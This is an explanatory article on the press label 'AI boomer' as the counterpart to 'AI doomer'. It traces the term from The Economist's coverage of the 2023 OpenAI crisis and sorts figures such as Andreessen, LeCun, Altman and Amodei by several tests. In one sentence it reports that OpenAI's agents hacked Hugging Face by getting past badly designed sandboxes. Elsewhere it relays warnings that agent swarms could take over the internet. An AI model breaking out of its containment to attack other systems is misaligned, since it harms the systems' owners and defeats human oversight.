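# "AI boomers": the press label for AI optimists, paired with "doomers"

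## Where the label came from and how it spread

"AI boomer" is a press label for someone who stresses the good that artificial intelligence could do, plays down the danger of catastrophe and usually wants the technology to develop fast. Journalists pair it with "AI doomer", their word for someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy humanity. An early example is the American public radio segment *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, which NPR broadcast on 21 November 2023 (WSHU, 2023). The host, Michel Martin, said that The Economist called the two sides "boomers" and "doomers", and added that the first term had nothing to do with baby boomers.

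A few other terms come up alongside the two labels. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. TechTarget places the movement's rise in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2000s. Part of the movement works on catastrophic risk from AI.

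### The two words before AI

People used "doomer" online for years before applying it to AI. In the 2000s it circulated on forums about peak oil, the point at which the world's oil output starts to fall for good. Some forum members expected society to collapse soon afterwards and prepared for it. By 2018 users of the image board 4chan were drawing a family of cartoon characters whose names ended in "-oomer", after "boomer". Their Doomer was a man in his twenties who had given up. Writers on climate change were using the word by 2019.

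In 2023 the word "doomer" spread to the debate about AI. After an open letter called for a six-month pause in work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used the word as an insult, describing doomers as people with "no evidence and no nuance". At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many industry leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, used the same word for people who shared his worry. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, he told The New York Times that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

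"Boomer" is harder to understand, because most readers know it as short for baby boomer, a person born in the two decades after the Second World War. The retort "OK boomer", which took off among younger people in 2019, made it a way to mock people as old and out of touch. Its slang meaning has since widened. A copy of the Wiktionary entry at Neon Vagabond includes the sense of a person too old to be familiar with recent technology, which is close to the opposite of an AI boomer, so Martin's disclaimer on the radio was useful.

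An older American sense of *boomer* fits the AI label much better. Green's Dictionary of Slang defines this boomer as "an enthusiast, esp. one who promotes or pushes a new enterprise", such as the opening of a new territory, and quotes a line about a boomer from Fargo who praised the place as "the best country in God's world". The historical dictionary WEHD has the same sense, with a line from the London Times of 1883 about "a North-Western boomer of great earnestness" and one from a Boston paper of 1885 about the Oklahoma boomers. Dictionary.com still lists it as "an enthusiastic supporter; booster", with the example of boomers who tell a town that it can double its size. The sense has faded, though, and Merriam-Webster's entry covers settlers who join a rush to a boom area, transient workers and baby boomers, but not promoters.

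Nothing in the early articles indicates that whoever first wrote "AI boomer" had the land promoters in mind. A writer who wanted an opposite for "doomer" needed only the rhyme and the ordinary word "boom".

The rhyme also has a precedent in the population debate of the 1980s. Bill Delaney (2023) recounts that debate in *The Ultimate Resource Argues in Favor of Population Growth* and calls the two sides "doomsters" and "boomsters" throughout. The American biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted famine and epidemics in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The American economist Julian Simon answered in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people produce more than they consume and overcome shortages through invention. In 1980 they bet $1,000 on whether the inflation-adjusted prices of chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over ten years. Ehrlich picked the metals and expected all five prices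 to rise. All five fell, although the world's population had grown by 800 million, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Those names were in print by 2 December 1990, when John Tierney wrote about the bet in The New York Times Magazine. He named the rival camps as Malthusians and Cornucopians, or "sometimes simply the doomsters and the boomsters", in a passage that the blog Afflictor reproduces in *He Argues That Population Growth Constitutes Not A Crisis*. The word "sometimes" suggests that Tierney was repeating names already in use. By 1993 the pair was familiar enough for the American Institute for Economic Research to use it in a chapter title, *Boomsters 1, Doomsters 0*.

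The two quarrels are similar in subject as well as in name. Delaney thinks the boomsters and doomsters were fundamentally arguing about government control versus market freedom, and the AI camps argue about regulation. But this similarity doesn't prove that the AI label came from the earlier one. None of the 2023 coverage mentions Simon or Ehrlich, and English has few other cheerful words that rhyme with "doom", so two sets of writers could easily have chosen the same rhyme thirty years apart.

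### The search for an opposite, 2023

For much of 2023, people worried about AI had a catchy label, "doomers", but there was no equivalent for those who weren't worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, asked for a short, catchy counterpart that carried "exactly the same level of implied respect". Zvi Mowshowitz relayed the request in *AI #14* (2023), an early June issue of his weekly newsletter, under the heading "What Do We Call Those Unworried People?" The best Mowshowitz could come up with was "Faithers", which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had also suggested.

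Readers' suggestions were not much more respectful. One proposed "Mary Sues", after the implausibly perfect heroines of amateur fiction, because they thought the unworried were indulging in wish fulfilment. Another offered "AI maniacs". A third divided people into doomers, "deniers" (who hold that powerful AI will not come this century, if ever) and "foomers", meaning accelerationists who expect everything to work out. "Foomers" was an odd choice, since "foom" already meant the sudden runaway in an AI's abilities that Yudkowsky feared. Someone else had been using "Vroomers" and now liked "Sunnysiders". "Doers" came from an email by the economist Tyler Cowen, and one commenter found it short, clear and inoffensive but not symmetrical with "doomers".

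Commenters argued over whether to call the whole unworried camp "deniers". One objected that the word, borrowed from the climate debate, implied stronger evidence for AI doom than there was. Another replied that the deniers were the ones confidently dismissing something. The exchange shows that the request was hard to meet because people who disagreed about the risk also disagreed about how respectful a label should be. Nobody suggested "boomer", although it is short, rhymes with "doomer", and is hardly ruder.

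Other writers that summer used different names for the optimists. Fabrizio Fantini (2023), in *Forget AI doomers and utopists*, an opinion piece that Euronews ran on 8 August, contrasted doomers with "utopists". A forum post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public and for policymakers*, called the extreme optimists "boosters". The post is undated, but its writer refers to the investor Marc Andreessen's phrase about AI saving the world as recent, and Andreessen published the essay of that name in June 2023. If the post does date from that summer, "booster" was used for AI optimists some months before the earliest known use of "boomer".

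Searches turn up no dated example of "AI boomers" in this sense from before 17 November 2023. This is weak evidence that the term wasn't used earlier, because the rhyme with "doomers" is easy to come up with, much online talk leaves no searchable trace, and searches for the phrase return many unrelated results about older people. Nobody can safely credit the first use to any person or publication.

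### November 2023

The label surfaced during a crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in solidarity. Investors and some employees spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, but late on 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. The next day Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and a group of colleagues would join his firm. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and by 22 November the company had agreed to do so.

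The board explained little, and journalists looked for a larger conflict behind the dismissal. The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* (2023) on 19 November, with the subtitle "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance", and updated it the next day. The magazine defined doomers as people who believe that "left unchecked, AI poses an existential risk to humanity" and therefore want stricter regulation. It defined boomers as people who "play down fears of an AI apocalypse" and stress the technology's potential to "turbocharge progress".

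The Economist defines doomers by a belief and the policy that follows from it, but defines boomers by a hope and their attitude to other people's fears. It gives the boomers' preferred policy, lighter regulation and faster development, only later in the article, where it also names people and firms on each side. Both words are in quotation marks when they are first defined, which could mean that the writers coined them or that they had heard others use them.

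The article spread quickly. On 20 November The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* relayed both terms to Korean readers and credited The Economist. The magazine Al Majalla reprinted the article with its definitions, and so did the Australian news site The Nightly, under the heading *The Economist: Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*. Many of the people who saw "boomers" that week were therefore reading the same few sentences, so each reprint may not count as a separate case of the word in use.

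The meaning of the labels began to change as soon as other people had to explain them. Martin's guest on NPR, David Kiron of MIT Sloan Management Review, used "boomers" in roughly The Economist's sense, for people who see AI changing the world for the better through medicine, scientific breakthroughs and more efficient businesses. But he described doomers as worried about sinister actors manipulating AI, a decline in human creativity and learning, and the effect on relationships. He did not mention extinction. A listener could have concluded that anyone uneasy about chatbots in schools was a doomer and everyone else was a boomer.

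Gina Helfrich, in *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, stayed closer to the original. Helfrich, who works on technology ethics at the University of Edinburgh, wrote as Altman's return was becoming likely. She used the full phrase "AI boomers" for "techno-optimists" eager to hasten the benefits they expect from advanced AI, and "AI doomers" for those who fear for humanity's survival. In her account, both camps are waiting for AGI, which the boomers hope for and the doomers dread. She wrote that the camps are "sometimes referred to" in this way, which was accurate because the label had been in print for only a few days.

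Plenty of coverage of the same events didn't use the label "boomers". On the day The Economist's article appeared, Nick Lichtenberg (2023) wrote of accelerationists and doomers in a Fortune article, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Dazed put doomers at one end of the spectrum and believers in "effective accelerationism", an online movement for faster technological progress, at the other. On 22 November, *Some Quick Observations on the OpenAI Upheaval* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, suggested that "AI Optimists vs. AI Doomers" might be the most common way to describe the two sides. This was an impression rather than a count, but the blogger was following the story and listing the available names. All of these writers used "doomer" but differed on what to call the other side.

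### Later use and the rival names

Uses of "AI boomers" would be difficult to count reliably, because a search for the two words together also returns articles about older people. *AI is okay with boomers* (Oreskovic, 2023), for example, published in Fortune on 14 December 2023, is about older people who were taking to chatbots. Dated examples can show that a word was in use at a given time, but not how common it was.

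People continued to use the label after the week that made it known. The journalist Karen Hao used the pair in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book on OpenAI, and the futurist Gerd Leonhard titled a talk *Boomers Doomers AI*, which appears on a website with a 2026 copyright line. However, clear later examples are scarce, and rival labels are easier to find.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (27 February 2024) came close to the label but did not use it. The headline read "AI's doom or boom", but the text put "doomers" on one side and Andreessen, with his effective accelerationism, on the other. On 18 March, The New Yorker published Andrew Marantz's "O.K., Doomer", whose title plays on the generational "boomer". Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, cited Marantz in a column for Communications of the ACM and called AI enthusiasts boosters and pessimists doomers. She kept "Boomer"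 for her own generation, which she presented as unimpressed by both camps and skeptical of the hype. Her column sets "you, ardent Doomer/Booster" against "I, blasé Boomer".

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also used rhyming labels, but "boomer" wasn't one of them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* reports that in January 2025 he divided people into four groups: doomers, who want to stop AI as an existential threat; gloomers, who expect it to take jobs and displace people; zoomers, who want to go full speed ahead; and bloomers, who are hopeful but favor some caution. He counted himself a bloomer. The Economist's boomer had been both optimistic and impatient, and Hoffman used "bloomer" for the optimism and "zoomer" for the impatience. Like "boomer", "zoomer" can cause confusion because it is also a generation's nickname, in this case for people born around the turn of the century.

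By September 2026, some headlines paired "doomers" with "boosters" instead of "boomers". On 15 September the South African broadcaster eNCA published *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate from the news agency AFP. The word "boosters" appears only in the headline; the text calls these people "accelerationists" and describes them as the diametric opposites of doomers. Euronews published *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) within hours. Its German and Italian editions kept both English words, while the French edition used "alarmistes" and "partisans" and the Portuguese edition wrote of sceptics and enthusiasts.

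## Who is called a boomer, and by what test

When journalists call someone an AI boomer, they may be going by any of five tests:

1. Risk: the person plays down the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.
2. Speed: the person wants companies to develop AI faster.
3. Rules: the person opposes strict regulation.
4. Market position: the person runs or backs a firm that is trying to catch up with the leaders, or favours open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.
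5. AGI: the person expects AGI soon and expects it to be wonderful.

Many people pass some of these tests and fail others, and writers seldom say which tests they are using. A single word can still seem enough because people who pass one test often pass the others.

### The Economist's sorting, November 2023

The Economist defined boomers partly by their attitude to risk, but it used other tests when naming them. It put Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, at the head of the boomers, and said the whole camp believed AI development should go faster. It also listed others who "appear to sympathise": Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher; and start-ups such as Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, and the French model-maker Mistral AI.

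The only evidence the magazine gave for these sympathisers was that they had argued for less restrictive regulation. Someone can want lighter rules without wanting faster AI development or thinking the danger is small. The case for calling Ng or Mistral a boomer was therefore much weaker than the case for calling Andreessen one.

The magazine named Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start a rival, Anthropic, as one of the worriers. It wrote that Microsoft and other big technology firms also worried about safety but were "not as doomery". Altman "seemed to have sympathy with both groups", since he publicly called for guardrails while pushing OpenAI to build more powerful models and launch new products. Two companies fitted neither side. Meta was a giant, but it helped start-ups by giving its models away. It hoped that their inventions would eventually keep its users hooked. Apple hardly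 talked about AI, and its executives preferred the term "machine learning".

Other outlets dropped much of this caution when they summarised the article. The Asia Business Daily reported that The Economist had put Amodei in the doomer camp "along with big tech companies like Microsoft (MS) and Amazon". The Economist had set Microsoft apart from the real doomers, and had mentioned Amazon only as a company that planned to invest up to $4bn in Anthropic. The mistake is understandable, because the article later described doomers as early movers with deep pockets and discussed Microsoft and Amazon as backers of the early winners. A reader who combined the two passages would conclude that both companies were doomers, although neither had said anything in the article about human extinction.

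### Karen Hao's two factions

Karen Hao used the words in a narrower sense. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she describes one group that wanted to slow or even stop AI development and another that wanted to go as fast as possible. She writes that the two "became colloquially known as the Doomers and Boomers". She defined them differently in a Democracy Now! interview, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025). There she said that both factions believe AGI is possible and coming soon, but boomers think it will bring utopia and doomers think it will destroy humanity.

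Hao met at least one researcher who identified as a boomer. In another broadcast of the interview, Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she recalls him telling her that once AGI arrives, "Everything becomes perfect." She asked how AGI would feed people who have no food on the table now. He wasn't sure, but he thought it might help the middle class, perhaps through cash payouts. He could not tell her who would pay them.

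A boomer in Hao's sense has to pass the AGI test, which The Economist's definition did not require. Hao's boomers also worked at OpenAI, an early mover with proprietary models, and The Economist's commercial reasoning linked that kind of company with doomers.

She told Democracy Now! that when she asked boomers and doomers whether Altman was one of them, both groups said yes. She explains this by saying that Altman is very good at telling people what they need to hear. In her account, OpenAI's board leaned towards the doomers and had thought that he did too. By November 2023 its members suspected that he leaned towards the boomers, and they had also found inconsistencies in what he told them about who owned certain entities connected with OpenAI. They fired him because they had lost trust in him.

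In *Gods and Demons*, many people are unsure which side Altman is on, and the more charitable ones see a chief executive in the middle who has to represent everyone in his company. The uncertainty could also have arisen whatever his character, because he had warned Congress that the industry could do serious harm but had also released products quickly. Colleagues could honestly have taken him for a doomer if they judged him on risk, or a boomer if they judged him on speed.

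### AFP's three groups, September 2026

AFP's guide puts a third group between doomers and accelerationists, made up of companies that are "proceeding with caution". It names Amodei, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yudkowsky as doomers. It describes accelerationists as people who believe that technological progress is inevitable and good for society, and who also make their fortunes from it. It lists Andreessen, the former White House AI czar David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

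AFP also puts LeCun in the accelerationist group, because he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger. The Economist had used a different test, putting him with the boomers because of his views on regulation.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon make up the cautious middle. AFP describes OpenAI as a company that talks about AI's dangers "while still accelerating". Three days before the guide appeared, Altman had publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow* (Gupta, 2026) quotes his post: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." AFP's description could still have been right, because Altman could support a slowdown before OpenAI had slowed down. But judging only by his stated views, he had moved a long way towards the people AFP called doomers.

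### Does money explain the split?

The accelerationists in AFP's account accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. The Economist made a milder version of this argument in 2023. It observed that the doomers were well-funded early movers with proprietary models, while the boomers were more likely to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open source.

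OpenAI's ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in its first two months, and Anthropic was by then worth $25bn. Newcomers could still disrupt the market, so the leading companies had a commercial reason to want stricter rules, whatever they thought about extinction. Google insiders had admitted in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open-source competitors. President Biden's new executive order imposed reporting requirements that might in time apply to open-source models too. Venture capitalists may have liked open source because it gave their start-ups a way to catch up, or a powerful model for free. The Economist also pointed out that none of the companies that signed the statement on extinction had paused its own work.

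The argument still works fairly well for Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. Hao reports in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* that by January 2025 OpenAI's valuation had topped $157bn and Anthropic was close to a deal at $60bn. On 19 November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic had listed on the stock market that day, and described a close race between the two companies' newest models. Their chief executives had also called for a slowdown in September, which could protect a lead. Tan still argues that small companies can't absorb the cost of safety rules.

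The other early winners do not fit this pattern well. AFP's guide describes Google, Microsoft and Amazon as veterans of talking about safety while keeping regulation to a minimum. Altman does not fit it consistently either, because his stance on regulation changed while OpenAI remained an early mover. Hao told Democracy Now! that Altman welcomed regulation when he testified to the Senate under Biden, but returned under Trump to ask for a "light-touch approach", arguing that America would otherwise lose to China.

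The boomers of 2026 are also hard to describe as underdogs. Nvidia sells the chips on which the whole industry depends. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the number one threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups, but Andreessen has long sat on the board of Meta, as Masnick pointed out on the blog Techdirt in June 2026. LeCun has left Meta to start a challenger, AMI Labs, but he raised a reported $1bn in his first funding round, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Andreessen and his allies also spend lavishly on political campaigning, and Anthropic is leading an effort to match them.

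The open-source side has changed too. The Economist's examples were American and European, but StationLM's *The a16z Show*, a summary of an a16z podcast, uses a Chinese model, Kimi, to show how quickly open-source systems are closing the gap with the leaders. Open source gives start-ups a cheap way to catch up, but American investors who favour it now also have a foreign competitor to consider.

Anthropic's early history is probably the best evidence that money isn't the whole explanation. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei and his co-founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman over how seriously to take the risk that AI would devastate civilisation, and this was a critical reason they left OpenAI. When they announced Anthropic in 2021, it was a newcomer with no lead to protect. Commercial interest may have made it easier for them to keep asking for strict rules, but it doesn't explain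 why they were worried to begin with.

### Four people and five tests

Andreessen, LeCun, Altman and Amodei appear in both The Economist's article and AFP's guide, so they make a useful worked example.

The four divide on risk as their labels suggest. In June 2023, Andreessen complained of "a lot of hysterical freakout" (Fortune, 2023). In a conversation from the same month, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), which his firm reissued in January 2026, he argues that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was also untroubled that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, which he blamed on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

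Amodei, by contrast, warned in September that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). An AFP report from the same weekend, published in Gulf News as *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, says Altman and Elon Musk joined him in warning that rapid progress could be reckless. LeCun told Forlini that Altman and Amodei were frightening the public by saying, in his paraphrase, that AI "can kill us all".

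The speed test needs more care, because opposing a slowdown is a weaker position than wanting to speed up. LeCun rejected calls for a slowdown at an event in Seoul on 12 October, but he did not ask for more speed there (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean site iNews24). Andreessen comes closer to asking for it. According to the summary of his June 2026 interview in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. The summary cites regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure. Altman's support for a slower pace predates September, because CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported it in July. Amodei's position may have changed more. Hao's book, published the year before, describes him as wanting to accelerate the development of AI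 while holding back its adoption.

Andreessen is again the clearest case on rules, since he wants open markets rather than regulation to shape AI. LeCun's position is milder, since he accepts some standards. He told his audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* contrasts his open-source approach with Amodei's support for strict regulation.

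The AGI test produces a very different grouping. Andreessen said in May 2026 that the latest models were already "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*. His firm's page for the same interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), gives his view that AI's long-term impact will be "overwhelmingly positive". But in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), published a month earlier, he said that both utopians and doomers overestimate the pace of change, because the world is messy and has eight billion people.

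Altman easily passes the test. He wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", and a few months earlier he had predicted "massive prosperity" and a future too bright to describe. LeCun fails it, at least on timing. Dina reports that he considers large language models useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. AMI Labs is working on a different kind of AI, which learns how the physical world behaves. In Seoul he acknowledged that current AI does more than reproduce human knowledge in mathematics and software, but he expected progress to be gradual and ruled out the sudden arrival of an AI that could dominate humanity.

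Amodei passes only part of the test, because he thinks AGI could be wonderful but doesn't take it for granted that it will be. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described how powerful AI could speed up medicine and reduce poverty, and he thought it might arrive as early as 2026. When he called for the slowdown, he still praised AI's benefits but added that "fully addressing the risks requires even more prudence", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

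| Test | Andreessen | LeCun | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays down catastrophic risk | Yes: June 2023, Fortune | Yes: October 2026, Forlini | No: September 2026, Gulf News | No: September 2026, Berkowitz |
| Wants faster development | Yes: June 2026, Andreessen and Girishankar | Partly, opposes a slowdown: October 2026, 박 | No: September 2026, Gupta | No: September 2026, The Times of Israel |
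| Opposes strict regulation | Yes: June 2026, Andreessen and Girishankar | Mostly: November 2023, The Economist | Yes in 2025, Democracy Now!; no in September 2026, Gulf News | No: September 2026, Gulf News |
| Challenger firm or open source | Partly, backs start-ups but sits on Meta's board: July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz; June 2026, Masnick and Bode | Yes: July 2026, Dina | No: January 2025, Hao | No: November 2026, Mowshowitz |
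| Expects AGI soon and wonderful | Yes, thinks it is here: May 2026, TechRadar | No: July 2026, Dina | Yes: January 2025, TechRadar | Partly: September 2026, The Times of Israel |

Only Andreessen comes close to passing all five tests. For the others, the label depends on which test a writer prefers. LeCun is a boomer by The Economist's definition but not by the one Hao gave in her interview, because he does not expect AGI soon. Altman passes Hao's test but fails The Economist's. His label can also go out of date quickly, since anyone judging him on regulation would have reached a different answer in 2025 than in September 2026.

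Andreessen and LeCun have different reasons for being calm. LeCun isn't afraid of current AI partly because he doesn't think it is clever enough to control anyone. If he became convinced that today's models were on the way to general intelligence, he would lose one of his main reasons for dismissing the danger. Andreessen isn't afraid even though he is convinced that today's models have already reached general intelligence.

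## How far boomers and effective accelerationists are the same people

The Economist wrote in November 2023 that the people it called boomers "espouse a worldview called 'effective accelerationism'", which it summed up as the belief that AI development should go faster. The movement, e/acc for short, has a doctrine that also covers physics and the future of the human species. Andreessen had publicly sided with the movement by then, but a person can argue for lighter regulation, as LeCun and Ng had, without taking a view on physics or the future of the species.

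### What e/acc teaches

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement its early members disliked from the start. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, Beff recalls meeting a user called bayeslord and a few others in Twitter's audio rooms, where they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it.

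Beff was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who had founded the AI start-up Extropic. Forbes identified him two weeks after the OpenAI crisis began, in *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). Verdon told Baker-White that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July. They start from work by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter organises itself when energy flows through it. In their version, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Living things do this well, and do more of it when they multiply, so evolution follows as a special case. Intelligence is a faster form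 of the same process, because it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. They also see capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it makes these meta-organisms compete and directs resources to the ones most useful to civilisation.

Verdon and bayeslord draw on biology to argue against regulation. As they state it in their notes, Fisher's theorem of natural selection is that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If every member is equally fit, selection has no effect. They infer that a civilisation needs variety to adapt, and that regulators reduce variety because they have to simplify whatever they want to control. Regulators, they add, never have enough information to steer something as chaotic as a society. They conclude that people should let markets find the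 uses of a new technology and help speed up the whole process, which they call following the "will of the universe".

The physics doesn't support that last step, because even if the universe favours futures that use more energy, that is no reason to want them. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this with a story about a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe has other plans for her nutrients. If it were futile to resist physics, there would be little need for a movement to promote those futures. The argument about information is stronger. It resembles Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning and doesn't depend on the thermodynamics.

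Humans have no special place in this scheme. The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some members, Verdon among them, consider themselves post-humanists and think that intelligence will have to move into non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. The notes compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth, but they don't call for anyone's death. They also dismiss the fear that unconscious "zombie" machines might take over, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete them. This argument relies on another speculation in the notes, that consciousness appears by itself once an intelligence is large enough.

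### Andreessen's version

Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on 16 October, a month before the OpenAI crisis. It describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls letting people die in this way "a form of murder". A doomer could agree that people will die because of delay, but reply that extinction would kill more.

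The manifesto doesn't address that reply. It lists "existential risk" with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the many names for what it calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. This groups people who worry about biased algorithms with people who worry about extinction. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. They include central planning, deceleration and the precautionary principle, but also monopolies and cartels.

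He is just as confident about jobs. He argues that machines that augment people will make them more productive, which raises wages, which creates demand and then new supply, "with no upper bound". He also says that comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains by specialising in what they do relatively best, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle suggests that people would still have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on what they earned.

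Andreessen's manifesto openly draws on e/acc. Its list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, although the list is roughly alphabetical, which puts Twitter handles at the top. 404 Media pointed out that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and echoed the group's language. The manifesto and e/acc's text both describe the market as "a form of intelligence", praise variance, and cite Nick Land, the British philosopher behind an earlier accelerationism.

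But Andreessen's manifesto leaves out the thermodynamics and post-humanism of effective accelerationism. He writes that people will always be "the masters of technology", with machines working for them. He also names Julian Simon, the boomster who won the bet with Paul Ehrlich, as a patron saint, and takes from him the idea that people are the ultimate resource. Andreessen wants the population to grow to 50 billion or more, which would be an odd goal for someone with no particular allegiance to biology.

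### Common enemies, different reasons

The two groups were easiest to confuse during the OpenAI crisis. The day after the board fired Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", as Lichtenberg reported. Beff wrote that nobody would trust "EAs and Doomers" again and advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". The investor Joe Lonsdale later described e/acc as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". Any boomer could accept that description, since it requires only opposition to those movements.

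But people who oppose the doomers can hold different beliefs. LeCun dismisses the idea that machines will come to dominate humanity. Verdon expects intelligence to leave the human body behind and thinks this would be good, so he might agree with a doomer that machines will succeed us. The Economist defines a boomer as someone who plays down fears of an apocalypse, which does not fit Verdon well because he welcomes part of what the doomers fear.

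During the crisis, a source told The Free Press that almost all the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset", which suggested that e/acc had spread far beyond its founders. Altman had tweeted in 2022 that "you cannot outaccelerate me". But the staff's threat is poor evidence of their philosophy. Hao told Democracy Now! that a share sale worth millions of dollars to some employees had not yet closed, and that they feared losing the money if Altman left. The letter was also signed by Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped to remove Altman and had reportedly once commissioned a wooden effigy of a dangerous AGI and burned it at a company retreat.

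Hao's self-described boomer, with his idea of cash payouts, is a better guide to what an optimist inside the industry might believe. In her account, he did not mention entropy or any duty to the universe. He is only one researcher, but his hopes are ordinary ones that a person can hold without having heard of Beff Jezos.

### Optimists who are also afraid

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days that November, had put himself on both sides. VICE's *'I'm a Doomer'* collected his old posts. In April 2023 he said e/acc "rejects reality". By August he was calling himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AGI, which he compared to a pit trap with spikes on the road to progress. In September he said that if AI was moving at a speed of 10 and a pause meant 0, he wanted 1 or 2.

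Shear's position is coherent because someone can want faster drug approvals and more nuclear power and still think AGI is too dangerous to build. Sorting people into boomers and doomers makes this sound contradictory because it treats their attitude to AGI as a measure of their attitude to technology in general. In July 2023, when another user argued that e/acc was turning into plain technological optimism, Shear replied that he was a techno-optimist too.

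Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He compares AI systems to creatures that people would prefer to see as "a pile of clothes on a chair". He writes that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real", and that people have to master their fear before they can tame the creature. He says he came to this view reluctantly, after a career as a technology journalist fascinated by his subject.

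Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to turn the same mixture into a programme. His 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism" appeared in late November 2023, and Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to Andreessen. Buterin called his feelings about techno-optimism "warm, but nuanced". He agreed with e/acc that regulators are too slow to approve medicines and that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. But he thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it was a new kind of mind that might overtake ours. He thought it could wipe people out or keep them as pets, and that it could also let a few hundred rulers watch and control a whole country.

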